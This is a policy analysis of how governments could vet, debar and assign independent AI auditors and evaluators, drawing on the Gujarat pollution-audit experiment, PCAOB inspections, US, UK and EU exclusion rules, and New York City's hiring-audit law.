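The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment there on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

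Gujarat already had the kind of rules a careful legislator might write for AI auditors. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and get recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor whose reports proved inaccurate could lose its certification, and its reports on other plants could be declared void. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it would cost to take the readings, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them.

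The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
2. The auditor got a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers re-tested a random 20% of the audits without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places.
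4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-tests.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when the re-test showed it wasn't. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new arrangement, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

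Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. If the old system made ordinary auditors lie, banning the ones who got caught would have brought in others with the same reasons to lie.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped on its own. They also suggest the higher fees may have given auditors more to lose if the state decertified them. Losing a $250 job that barely covers its costs isn't much of a threat, so decent pay and the power to ban may work better together than either does alone. The researchers caution that their results may not apply in other industries or countries.

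### A regulator under pressure

The PCAOB's latest inspections raise a doubt about relying on one body to decide which auditors are bad. It found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it inspected at the four biggest US audit firms in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post puts the odds of that drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000, and estimates that the overall rate would have been 14% to 17% instead of 8% if earlier trends had continued.

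The firms may have improved, as they had for two years. But the SEC had also replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms can object privately to a draft report within 30 days, and the board can then remove findings before the public sees them. The blog's author suspects something like this happened but can't prove it, since the law keeps the process confidential.

A regulator of AI auditors could publish how many draft findings it dropped after firms objected, and why, without naming the firms' clients. It might also have an outside laboratory re-test some systems that its own inspectors had passed.

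### What carries over to AI auditing

Inspectors don't need special knowledge of accounting to catch copied files, so they could check AI auditors the same way, by comparing the working papers from one client's audit with those from the next. Sign-offs recorded seconds apart, like those at Borgers, would be just as suspicious in a test of a chatbot.

Excluding a merely careless AI auditor is harder without settled standards. Langenbucher argues that strict liability, which some scholars want for financial auditors, would suit AI auditors poorly while the rules are still changing. She prefers to set conditions in advance through accreditation and independence requirements. CMMC assessors have an easier task than AI evaluators because they check suppliers against 110 published requirements.

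An auditor of an AI developer's compliance falls in between. Whether a company ran the tests it promised is a factual question, and an auditor who didn't ask for the test records has plainly been careless. A state could therefore start barring people for careless compliance audits well before experts agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of advanced AI. They judge that the top two, which would leave the least room for a developer to deceive its auditor, aren't yet feasible. An auditor shouldn't lose its registration for failing to reach them.

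An AI test can be easier to repeat than a smokestack test, because a developer can store an unchanged copy of its model and let a second laboratory ask it the same questions, whereas the smoke an auditor measured two weeks ago is gone. If both laboratories use the same tools and number of attempts, one AI re-test could be a fairer check than one return visit to a factory.

An AI auditor with few clients would be less likely to face a re-test. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has a 20% chance of a re-test, a team with 15 audits has a 96% chance of facing at least one, while an AI auditor with three clients has a 49% chance. To bring the AI auditor's chance up to 96%, each of its audits would need about a two-thirds chance of a re-test. Patterns such as readings bunched just below a limit would also be hard to spot in so few reports, particularly if each developer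 sets its own limits.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally doesn't depend on good measurement, so a government could start now. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of alternatives to developers paying their own auditors. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its audit law. It could also collect the audit fee, pick an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms and pay it directly. Developers would object to opening their most valuable secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen, and some auditors on the list would have worked for a rival. Letting each developer strike one name and excluding firms with conflicts would address much of this. But the list would need more than three or four firms. Accounting had dozens ready to take on Borgers' clients.

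AI evaluators would also have to be inspected more often. An inspection every three years suits small accounting firms, whose clients file much the same kind of accounts each year, but an AI evaluator's methods could become obsolete twice in that time. Yearly inspections, with a ban on new clients for any firm that fails badly two years running, would have stopped Borgers from growing long before the SEC stepped in.

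## How far an exclusion reaches across states, countries and private work

A federal debarment binds federal agencies and, for larger subcontracts, the companies that sell to them. Suppose Harbor Testing, the fictional evaluator that made up 1,700 test answers, starts looking for other customers the day after its debarment in July 2027. Its name will be publicly listed on SAM.gov until February 2030, but most of the customers it approaches will still be allowed to hire it.

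### State agencies

Each state decides how a federal ban affects its own purchasing. Massachusetts automatically bars a contractor that a federal agency has debarred or suspended, unless a senior official finds in writing that special circumstances justify hiring it. Many other states have borrowed from the American Bar Association's Model Procurement Code, which allows but doesn't require a state to debar a firm that another government has debarred. The state must still open a case, notify Harbor and hear its reply. Florida's best-known exclusion list depends on a criminal conviction, which Harbor doesn't have. A Florida buyer could still learn of the ban, because state bid forms commonly include a question about debarments elsewhere, and could then refuse Harbor that one contract.

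The grant rules extend the federal ban to state agencies, which generally can't spend a federal grant on a contract worth $25,000 or more with a debarred firm. Federal funds pay for much of the cost of running food aid, Medicaid and unemployment benefits, so the rule would often cover a test of a state's benefits chatbot. Harbor's best chance is in a state that doesn't check the federal list, on a project the state pays for itself, such as testing a chatbot that answers questions about driver's licenses.

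The same grant rules bar a debarred firm from doing audits that federal law requires of grant recipients, however small the contract. A state legislature could add a similar rule to an AI audit law, which would bar firms on the federal list from those audits at almost no cost to the state.

### Private clients and required audits

Harbor can still sell to private clients. Langenbucher observes that most AI auditors currently work for clients that hire them voluntarily. Some of those clients will search for Harbor's name and decide not to hire it, but others may not check or may not mind the exclusion.

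This means an excluded firm's work can still reach the government indirectly. The fictional Calder Systems could pay Harbor for a general test of its benefits chatbot, as part of its private business, and later show the report to an agency as evidence that the product works. The ban would not apply, because it covers only awards and subcontracts. An agency can protect itself by asking vendors who did the tests they cite and by disregarding reports from excluded firms.

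Illinois's required audits are open to Harbor too. The law firm Cooley mentions no check for past debarments in its summary of the state's requirements for auditors. The firm's advice to developers on preparing for 2028 covers governance, record-keeping and legal privilege, but not checking the auditor's history. A cautious developer would avoid Harbor anyway, for fear of a penalty.

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit. According to Langenbucher, the auditor may not have helped develop the tool or have a financial stake in its vendor or the employer. Harbor could meet both conditions. Cooley also points to third-party audits under a South Carolina law on online services for children and independent testing under Vietnam's AI law, so a discredited auditor could find legally required work in a growing number of places. California's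 register won't help much when it becomes mandatory in 2029, because applicants don't have to disclose a federal debarment.

### The British debarment list

A British ministry has no duty to follow an exclusion listed on SAM.gov. It would judge Harbor's conduct for itself under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect on February 24, 2025. According to Mondaq's *Procurement Reform*, the act covers public bodies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland has its own rules.

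The act has mandatory and discretionary grounds for exclusion. Mandatory grounds include fraud and competition law infringements, but the fraud ground needs a conviction. Harbor would come under a discretionary ground, professional misconduct that calls its integrity into question. This covers dishonesty and serious breaches of ethical or professional standards, even if the standards are voluntary. The buyer must also conclude that the problem is continuing or likely to recur, much like the American test of present responsibility.

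Poor performance is also a discretionary ground for exclusion. It applies, for instance, when a firm did unsatisfactory work on a public contract and failed to improve after being given a proper chance. That makes it easier than in the United States to deal with an honest but incompetent evaluator like the fictional Aldgate Labs. A British buyer could exclude the firm from one tender because it had ignored a documented warning, but not if it had since hired a competent statistician.

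Fitzgerald, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *Procurement Pulse UK*, describe a case in which the High Court upheld the Department for Work and Pensions' decision to exclude a supplier for breaking the measures it had agreed to for managing conflicts of interest. An AI evaluator that broke a promise to keep its consultants away from its testers could expect similar treatment.

There is also a central debarment list. According to the Government Commercial Agency's *Debarment Review Service (DRS)*, the service investigates referrals and makes a recommendation, and a minister decides. The service may choose not to investigate. Buyers must notify it whenever they exclude a supplier, so it should see patterns that no single buyer would. The list can include foreign firms, according to Crowell & Moring's *Changes to the UK Procurement Regime in 2025*, and it also covers subcontractors.

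Buyers must normally exclude a firm listed on a mandatory ground, but they can choose whether to exclude one listed on a discretionary ground. Professional misconduct is a discretionary ground, so a British hospital could lawfully hire Harbor even if a minister listed it for that. A listed firm can challenge the listing in court. If the minister made a mistake, the court can order payment of the costs of bids the firm lost as a result, according to Welsh Government guidance.

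On August 3, 2026, the Ministry of Defence (2026) told a member of the public that no supplier had yet been added to the list. The ministry said it can't debar suppliers itself and can only notify the review service.

Inside Housing's *Government to investigate seven Grenfell suppliers under new Procurement Act* reported in the week the act took effect that the government planned to investigate seven companies named by the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. The inquiry had found "systematic dishonesty" among manufacturers of building products. More than 17 months later, none of the seven was on the list, which was still empty. Investigations of that size are slow, and the empty list doesn't show whether individual buyers have turned firms away. But a single faked chatbot report would be a small case for a service that still has its biggest investigations to finish.

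Since January 2026, British public buyers have had to publish notices of certain breaches and failures by suppliers and, for contracts worth more than £5 million, scores against performance targets. Most AI tests cost far less than that, so a mediocre evaluator's work would probably never get a public score.

### Britain's plan for a profession of AI auditors

The UK has no license or compulsory register for AI auditors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government chose to start by building a profession, which means agreeing on the skills and ethics the work needs and later certifying the people who have them. "Assurance" is the British term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and it includes auditing.

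The roadmap considered two other ways to raise quality. The first was to certify the processes that firms use, such as a particular kind of bias audit. The government worried that this would suggest experts agree on methods when they don't, that a certified process would be hard to update, and that the cost would shut out small firms. It cites a cybersecurity scheme in which approval took six months to a year on average. The second was to accredit whole firms, but there are still few technical standards to accredit them against. The roadmap also says that immediately setting up a regulated professional body with binding standards "may be premature".

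The government also wants the assurance industry to grow. According to the roadmap, the British market has 524 companies, was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. A license would keep some of those companies out. But the government also admits in the roadmap that the quality of what they sell is unclear. UKAS, the national accreditation service, has not accredited any of the organizations that issue the existing personal certifications, and one study cited in the roadmap suggests that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

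Certifying people has one advantage for exclusion. If the manager who ordered Harbor's staff to invent answers held a certificate, a professional body could withdraw it, and the withdrawal would still apply when the manager changed employers. But the scheme would be voluntary, so the next employer could hire the manager without a certificate.

Delivery of the roadmap started in 2026. In June the government launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, to do the groundwork, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and an account of what information auditors need from their clients. Certification would come later and probably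 begin with AI auditing. In December techUK called delivery of the roadmap "well underway" in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. UKAS is separately developing accreditation for organizations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. None of this work has yet produced a professional certificate that could be withdrawn from a bad AI auditor.

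The code of ethics may matter before any certificate does. Professional misconduct under the Procurement Act includes serious breaches of standards that apply to the supplier, whether or not those standards are compulsory. If the code requires auditors to keep their test logs and declare their clients, a buyer could cite it when excluding a firm that did neither. A firm that had never signed up to the code would argue that it didn't apply, so buyers would be safer making compliance a contract term.

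### Exclusion from tenders in the European Union

Public buyers in the EU follow a 2014 directive that each member state has written into its own law. A buyer may exclude a firm for grave professional misconduct that makes its integrity questionable, even without a conviction. It may also exclude a firm whose serious failures on an earlier public contract led to early termination, damages or a similar sanction. Member states can make these grounds compulsory. Exclusion on either ground can last at most three years from the relevant event.

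The firm has a right to show that it has reformed, which lawyers call "self-cleaning". It must pay or promise compensation, cooperate actively with investigators, and make concrete changes to its staff, organization and technical work that will prevent a repeat. The buyer can't exclude the firm if the evidence is good enough, and must explain why if it finds the evidence insufficient. An American debarring official weighs similar evidence but doesn't have to accept it.

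Suppose that by early 2029 Harbor has new owners, has repaid the $400,000 and pays another laboratory to repeat a fifth of its tests. A Dutch city might find this sufficient and have to let Harbor bid, even though Harbor's American ban has a year to run. A Spanish region could look at the same evidence and refuse. The EU's Court of Justice has held that each buyer must assess a firm's reliability itself and can't simply adopt another authority's assessment. That protects firms from one hostile official, but it also lets a dishonest evaluator apply to one buyer after another.

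EU institutions use a more centralized system for their own spending. Once they exclude a firm through the Early Detection and Exclusion System, it can't receive money from the EU budget anywhere. This would hurt an evaluator hoping to test models for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has proposed a new EU Public Procurement Act, but Fitzgerald and colleagues report that it is still under negotiation and unlikely to take effect soon.

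### Losing notified-body status

The EU's AI Act has a second route, which applies whoever pays for the work. Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a "notified body", an organization that a national authority has designated to check them before they go on sale. According to Langenbucher, a notified body's requirements include legal personality under a member state's law, independence from the companies it certifies, no part in designing the systems, competent staff and, usually, liability insurance. Harbor would have to set up a European company to apply. Its American debarment wouldn't automatically disqualify that company, but the authority would almost certainly consider it when judging the applicant's integrity.

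*Article 36*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the rules on removal. If the national authority has sufficient reason to think a body no longer meets the requirements or is failing in its duties, the authority must investigate without delay, tell the body its objections and let it reply. The authority then restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. It must act on poor work as well as dishonesty, so these rules could cover cases like Aldgate's as well as ones like Harbor's.

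A national authority might protect a local firm that brings in business from across the continent. The European Commission's *Article 37* addresses this by letting the Commission investigate any notified body whose competence is in doubt, and withdraw its designation if the member state fails to act.

The AI Act also plans for what happens to the excluded firm's old certificates. Imagine that a Dutch authority withdraws the status of Harbor Europe, an invented subsidiary, on March 1, 2029:

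| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2029 | The authority withdraws the designation and informs the Commission and the other member states |
| March 11, 2029 | Deadline for Harbor Europe to tell the companies it certified |
| June 1, 2029 | Deadline for the authority's report on how the withdrawal affects Harbor Europe's certificates |
| December 1, 2029 | Certificates that Harbor Europe issued properly expire, unless officials extend them |
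| March 1, 2030 | Deadline for another notified body to finish reassessing those systems |

The authority makes Harbor Europe withdraw any certificate that it shouldn't have issued. The rest stay valid for the first nine months only if officials confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them in writing. That body has 12 months to finish its assessment, so its clients will probably need the three-month extensions that the act allows. The authority must also make sure that somebody keeps the files. This process is better planned than the SEC's sudden ban on BF Borgers, but it depends on another notified body having time to do the work.

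This system has little to apply to yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that recent amendments to the AI Act pushed back the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in them for now, but requires these bodies to apply for AI Act status by January 28, 2028. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI, the British standards organization, is piloting assessments of biometric systems while it seeks designation.

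Few systems outside regulated products will need a notified body. The main ones are biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. An AI system that decides who qualifies for welfare benefits is also high-risk, but its developer checks it against the act's requirements itself and could hire Harbor to help.

The 2026 amendments also have the Commission choose the auditor for some AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, which will come under the AI Office. When one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission will assign the work to a notified body, and it can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the body directly. This is closer to the Gujarat arrangement than anything in American AI law is, because the auditor doesn't depend on the developer for its next job.

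### Digital Services Act auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have proven expertise and can't take a fee that depends on the result. It also can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit.

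These auditors need no designation and no official keeps a list of them, so nobody can strike them off. If an audit breaks the rules, the Commission can act against the platform, with fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it can't stop the same auditor from signing another platform's report the next year. An accounting firm might face discipline from its professional body, but a specialist technology firm has no such body. In Illinois, too, the penalties fall on the company under audit.

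This gap now affects AI directly. For AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, the 2026 amendments treat the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act as the "first point of entry" for judging the AI. Although the AI Office can still investigate for itself, a firm that had lost its notified-body status for faking tests could go on producing audits that are among the first documents officials read about a search engine's chatbot.

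### What the development banks agreed

In April 2010, the World Bank, the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development signed the best-known agreement among governments' institutions to honor each other's bans. If the World Bank debars a contractor for forging invoices on a road project, the other four normally bar it too, without investigating again.

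To make that acceptable, the banks first agreed on common definitions of fraud, corruption, collusion and coercion. They also agreed to separate investigators from decision-makers, give the accused notice and a chance to respond, and require a finding that the misconduct was more likely than not. Each of these conditions would raise a different problem for AI evaluators.

| What the banks require | How it would work for AI evaluators |
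|---|---|
| A shared definition of the offense | Feasible for invented results and false declarations of interest, but not yet for incompetence |
| A fair procedure before the ban | An American debarment would probably qualify; a suspension that starts before the firm can reply might not |
| A public decision | A SAM.gov listing is public but says little about the evidence |
| A ban longer than one year | Harbor's would count; the three-month bar that Western Australia gave Deloitte wouldn't |
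| An original finding, not a copy of somebody else's | One government would have to investigate properly before the others followed |
| A right to opt out | Needed when a government suspects that politics lay behind a ban |

Politics would probably be the hardest of these obstacles. European governments would be reluctant to commit to enforcing American exclusions after the Treasury's break with Booz Allen Hamilton and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, neither of which depended on proof of bad work. An opt-out helps, but the agreement would have little effect if governments used it often.

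Mutual recognition also spreads mistaken bans. Suppose five governments each have a 40% chance of catching a bad evaluator over some period, and a 2% chance of wrongly debarring an honest one. If they act separately, a bad firm keeps access to three of the five on average. If each automatically honors the others' bans, a bad firm has a 92% chance of losing all five, but an honest firm has a nearly 10% chance of the same. In a market with 45 honest firms and 5 bad ones, about 4.3 honest firms and 4.6 bad ones would be excluded everywhere. If the governments recognized only findings with an error rate of 0.2%, which is plausible for forged logs but not for disputes about test design, about 0.4 honest firms would be excluded.

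So an agreement on AI evaluators should start with fabrication and false declarations, and leave bad methods to each government's judgment. A more modest first step would be for governments to share evidence. British and American government institutes have already tested models together, and the two countries' purchasing agencies could agree to send each other the case file whenever they exclude an evaluator for dishonesty. A British buyer could then read the proof of forgery in Harbor's file and exclude the firm under existing law, without a treaty.

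## Evasion, scarce auditors and thin enforcement

Even if every government honored the ban on the fictional Harbor Testing, the people behind it could keep auditing through another business. Officials may also hesitate to ban a firm when few others can do its work, and they won't ban one unless somebody notices a bad audit.

### New companies and borrowed signatures

Suppose Harbor's owners open Quayside Labs a week after the debarment, with the same testers and computers. Quayside is an affiliate under the federal rules, but the debarment doesn't apply to it until an official names it, so someone first has to notice the connection. Shared owners, staff, premises or equipment are evidence of affiliation. California's register has no affiliate rule.

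A business can change owners and keep most of its staff. In 2023 the accounting firm PwC Australia lost the government's trust because partners had misused confidential tax plans. It sold its government consulting business to a private equity firm for one Australian dollar, and many of the staff moved to a new company, Scyne Advisory, which kept working for federal agencies. This wasn't evasion, because the sale was public and finance officials vetted the new company. But an owner who hid the link between the old and new companies could do much the same thing without the vetting.

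Changing the company's name is even cheaper. The best measurement of this practice comes from trucking, where regulators call the offenders "chameleon carriers". The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that 18% of new trucking applicants with signs of being chameleon carriers had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Federal bidding forms have asked companies to name any firm they replaced in the previous three years. If Quayside leaves out Harbor, the false statement is itself an offense.

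Staff can also move to a firm with a clean record, and most should be free to. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, rivals hired many of its partners and audit teams, few of whom had anything to do with Enron. But stopping the manager who ordered the invented answers takes a ban on that individual. Under US law, a barred accountant may not work on audits at any registered firm without the regulator's consent, and a firm that hires one breaks the law if it should have known about the bar. The rule for medical laboratories is broader and bars anyone who owned or ran a laboratory that lost its certificate from owning or running another for two years. Regulators invoked it in 2016 against Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. Federal debarment is weaker on this point because bidders must disclose only debarred owners and managers, so Harbor's manager could probably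 take a job as an ordinary tester without anyone reporting it.

Subcontracting is the hardest form of evasion to prevent, because an approved firm can sign the report while Harbor does the testing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could serve as a "front" for another firm. Something similar happened when BF Borgers used an unlicensed accountant, and Colorado's small fines didn't slow the firm. Financial regulators require any firm that plays a substantial role in a public company's audit to register. AI audits need subcontractors because few firms have experts in both biological weapons and computer security, so the practical rule is to require disclosure. Illinois will require each audit report to name everyone who worked on it, and an official could check those names against SAM.gov in a few minutes.

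### Auditors who keep the client happy

An auditor can also do poor work without breaking a rule that would justify a ban. Imagine two honest firms that disclose their methods and avoid conflicts of interest, so a debarring official would find nothing to investigate. One gives a model fifty attempts at a dangerous task and the other gives it five. The first reports a serious problem in 30% of its audits and the second in 10%. Suppose each firm starts with 50 clients, and half the developers that get a bad report switch to the other firm the next year. After five years, the stricter firm will have 33 clients and the lenient one 67. The lenient firm's share will eventually settle at 75%.

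The same thing happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl recalls that banks paid agencies to rate their packages of loans and went to a more compliant competitor when one refused the top grade. The government had certified these agencies, but Scholl argues that they had no reason to behave differently, because being strict would have lost them market share immediately, while any penalty was years away and too small to threaten them.

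AI evaluators depend on their clients for access as well as fees. A developer that dislikes a report can give its evaluator less time, or a slower connection, for the next model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers were getting days instead of weeks before a release, often through a single connection shared with other testers and capped in usage. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote the register law, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

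Anthropic's arrangements with its evaluators show how hard it is to avoid both kinds of dependence. In September 2026 it chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture was already the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that week urging that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems to fail that test, although as a customer it could take its coding business elsewhere.

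METR, a nonprofit, comes closer to independence. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics still question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR acknowledges on its website that it relies on the companies for access to their models and for the computing credits it uses to test them.

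### Taking the choice away from the client

If a regulator assigned auditors, the strict firm and the lenient one would each keep half the market, however many problems they reported. Assignment was one of four changes that together cut false passes by about 80% in the Gujarat pollution experiment. In South Korea, a listed company picks its own financial auditor for six years, and then the regulator picks one for the next three. But a developer that can't choose its auditor can't dismiss a bad one either, so the regulator has to watch quality more closely. The regulator also needs a law that gives the assigned auditor access, since a developer could otherwise deny it enough time and data.

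Pooled fees would cut the financial tie between auditors and the developers they audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, though it pays Accenture directly. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers, regulators and large business customers as possible payers, but find too little evidence to recommend any one model. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit drawing on months of direct evidence costs $1 million or more. Even for a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, $1 million is only 0.2% of that revenue. But a pool does little good if the developer still chooses who gets paid from it, because lenient firms would win the same clients.

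Rotation, which forces a company to change auditor every few years, looks like the weakest of the three. It stops an auditor from growing too close to one client, but the next client may pick the firm for its leniency. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, and its audits were still unreliable. A new auditor also has to learn a developer's systems. Rotating the lead auditor while keeping the firm would lose less knowledge and would suit a market with few firms.

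### Four auditors and nine developers

All three remedies depend on a supply of auditors. Suppose a country has four auditors, each able to audit three developers a year, and the law requires audits of nine developers.

| Auditors barred | Audits the others can do | Spare audits | Developers without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| One | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Three | 3 | 0 | 6 |

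Barring the first auditor leaves the other three with no spare capacity. If one of them then had to drop a client over a conflict of interest, nobody could take that client on. Barring a second auditor leaves three developers breaking the law through no fault of their own.

An official who faces this choice can have a good reason to leave a weak auditor in place. Suppose two of the four auditors catch 90% of serious weaknesses and the other two catch 60%. Each of the nine developers has one serious weakness, and the good auditors have five of them as clients while the weak auditors have four. On average, the nine audits miss 2.1 weaknesses. Barring one weak auditor reduces this to 1.8, because one of its clients moves to a good auditor and the other to the remaining weak one. Barring both raises it to 3.6, because three developers go unaudited. The official therefore has a reason not to bar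 the second weak auditor, and that auditor will know this if it understands the market.

A shortage of auditors can be a reason to tolerate clumsy ones for a while, but not ones that invent their results. If the two bad auditors catch nothing, 4.5 weaknesses go unnoticed when they stay in place, compared with 3.6 when both are barred. Customers can also see when a developer has no audit and be careful, whereas a forged report makes them less careful.

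Scholl writes that governments chose not to put large accounting firms out of business for fear of leaving too few. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000 in that case. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must get outside evaluations only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. If a European official barred one of the last qualified firms, developers might get fewer evaluations without breaching the code.

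There are alternatives to a full ban, and the same nine developers can be used to compare them:

| Response to the two weak auditors | Who audits the nine developers | Weaknesses missed, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Good firms 5, weak firms 4 | 2.1 |
| Bar both | Good firms 6, nobody 3 | 3.6 |
| Ban both from taking new clients | Good firms 6, weak firms 3 | 1.8 |
| Let both work only under supervision | Good firms 4, weak firms under supervision 5 | 1.4 |
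| Bar both and send in government evaluators | Good firms 6, government 3 | 0.9 |

A ban on new clients doesn't reduce coverage, and it stops a weak firm from growing as Borgers did. It doesn't help the clients that stay. In the third row, the good firms have room for only one of the four clients.

Under supervision, a good auditor reviews the weak one's plan and working papers before the report goes out. The table is based on a review taking a third as much work as an audit and halving the misses. Reviewing takes up the good firms' time, so weak firms do more of the audits, but the total still improves. If supervision caught only one miss in ten, the total would be worse than with no supervision. Supervision also doesn't make sense for a fabricator like Harbor, because the supervisor would have to repeat every test and could just do the audit instead.

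Government evaluators do best in the table because they are assumed to be as good as the best private firms. The work would cost perhaps $3 million or $4 million a year at the prices above, which is little for a national government. METR's experience suggests that hiring is the obstacle. In a year when every private auditor was sound, the government team could spend its time on re-tests.

### How many capable auditors exist

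In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on outside assessment of the most advanced AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI systems, at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its US counterpart had far less. Brundage and colleagues judged that these organizations couldn't meet the demand if every leading developer wanted the most thorough kind of audit, but could probably cover lighter audits with help from other fields.

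Funding for AI evaluators has since grown faster than their staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. It advertised salaries of up to $503,000 but still had only about 35 employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was talent. The main federal pay scale tops out below $200,000, so a government team would compete for the same people with less than half the top salary. Another new body, AVERI, has raised $7.5 million and wants 14 staff. However, The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes its work as advocacy for audits, so it adds little capacity to do them.

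The supply of auditors may grow fastest at large consultancies such as Accenture, which can retrain hundreds of people but also do a lot of business with the companies they would assess. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude some of these new auditors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the skills. They would let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, but not as lead auditors. Either idea would probably do more to free officials to bar a bad firm than any change to the debarment rules.

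Commentators disagree about whether mandates should wait for the supply of auditors to grow. The CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* argues that the state has in effect called for a whole profession, with peer review, accreditation and a way to hold auditors accountable. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* counters that audits don't start until 2028, that a firm legal demand will itself bring auditors into the market, and that the audit is modest because it checks a developer's compliance with its own framework. The center seems right that there will be enough auditors, since a law or accounting firm could learn to do such checks in two years. But the quality of the audits will depend on someone checking the auditors.

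### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced a required AI audit for longer than anywhere else, but has done so poorly. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. An employer that breaks the law can owe up to $1,500 per violation per day.

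The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It also licenses more than 45,000 businesses in over 45 industries, so AI audits are a small part of its work. It has relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 line, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the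 complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the details match DLA Piper's account.

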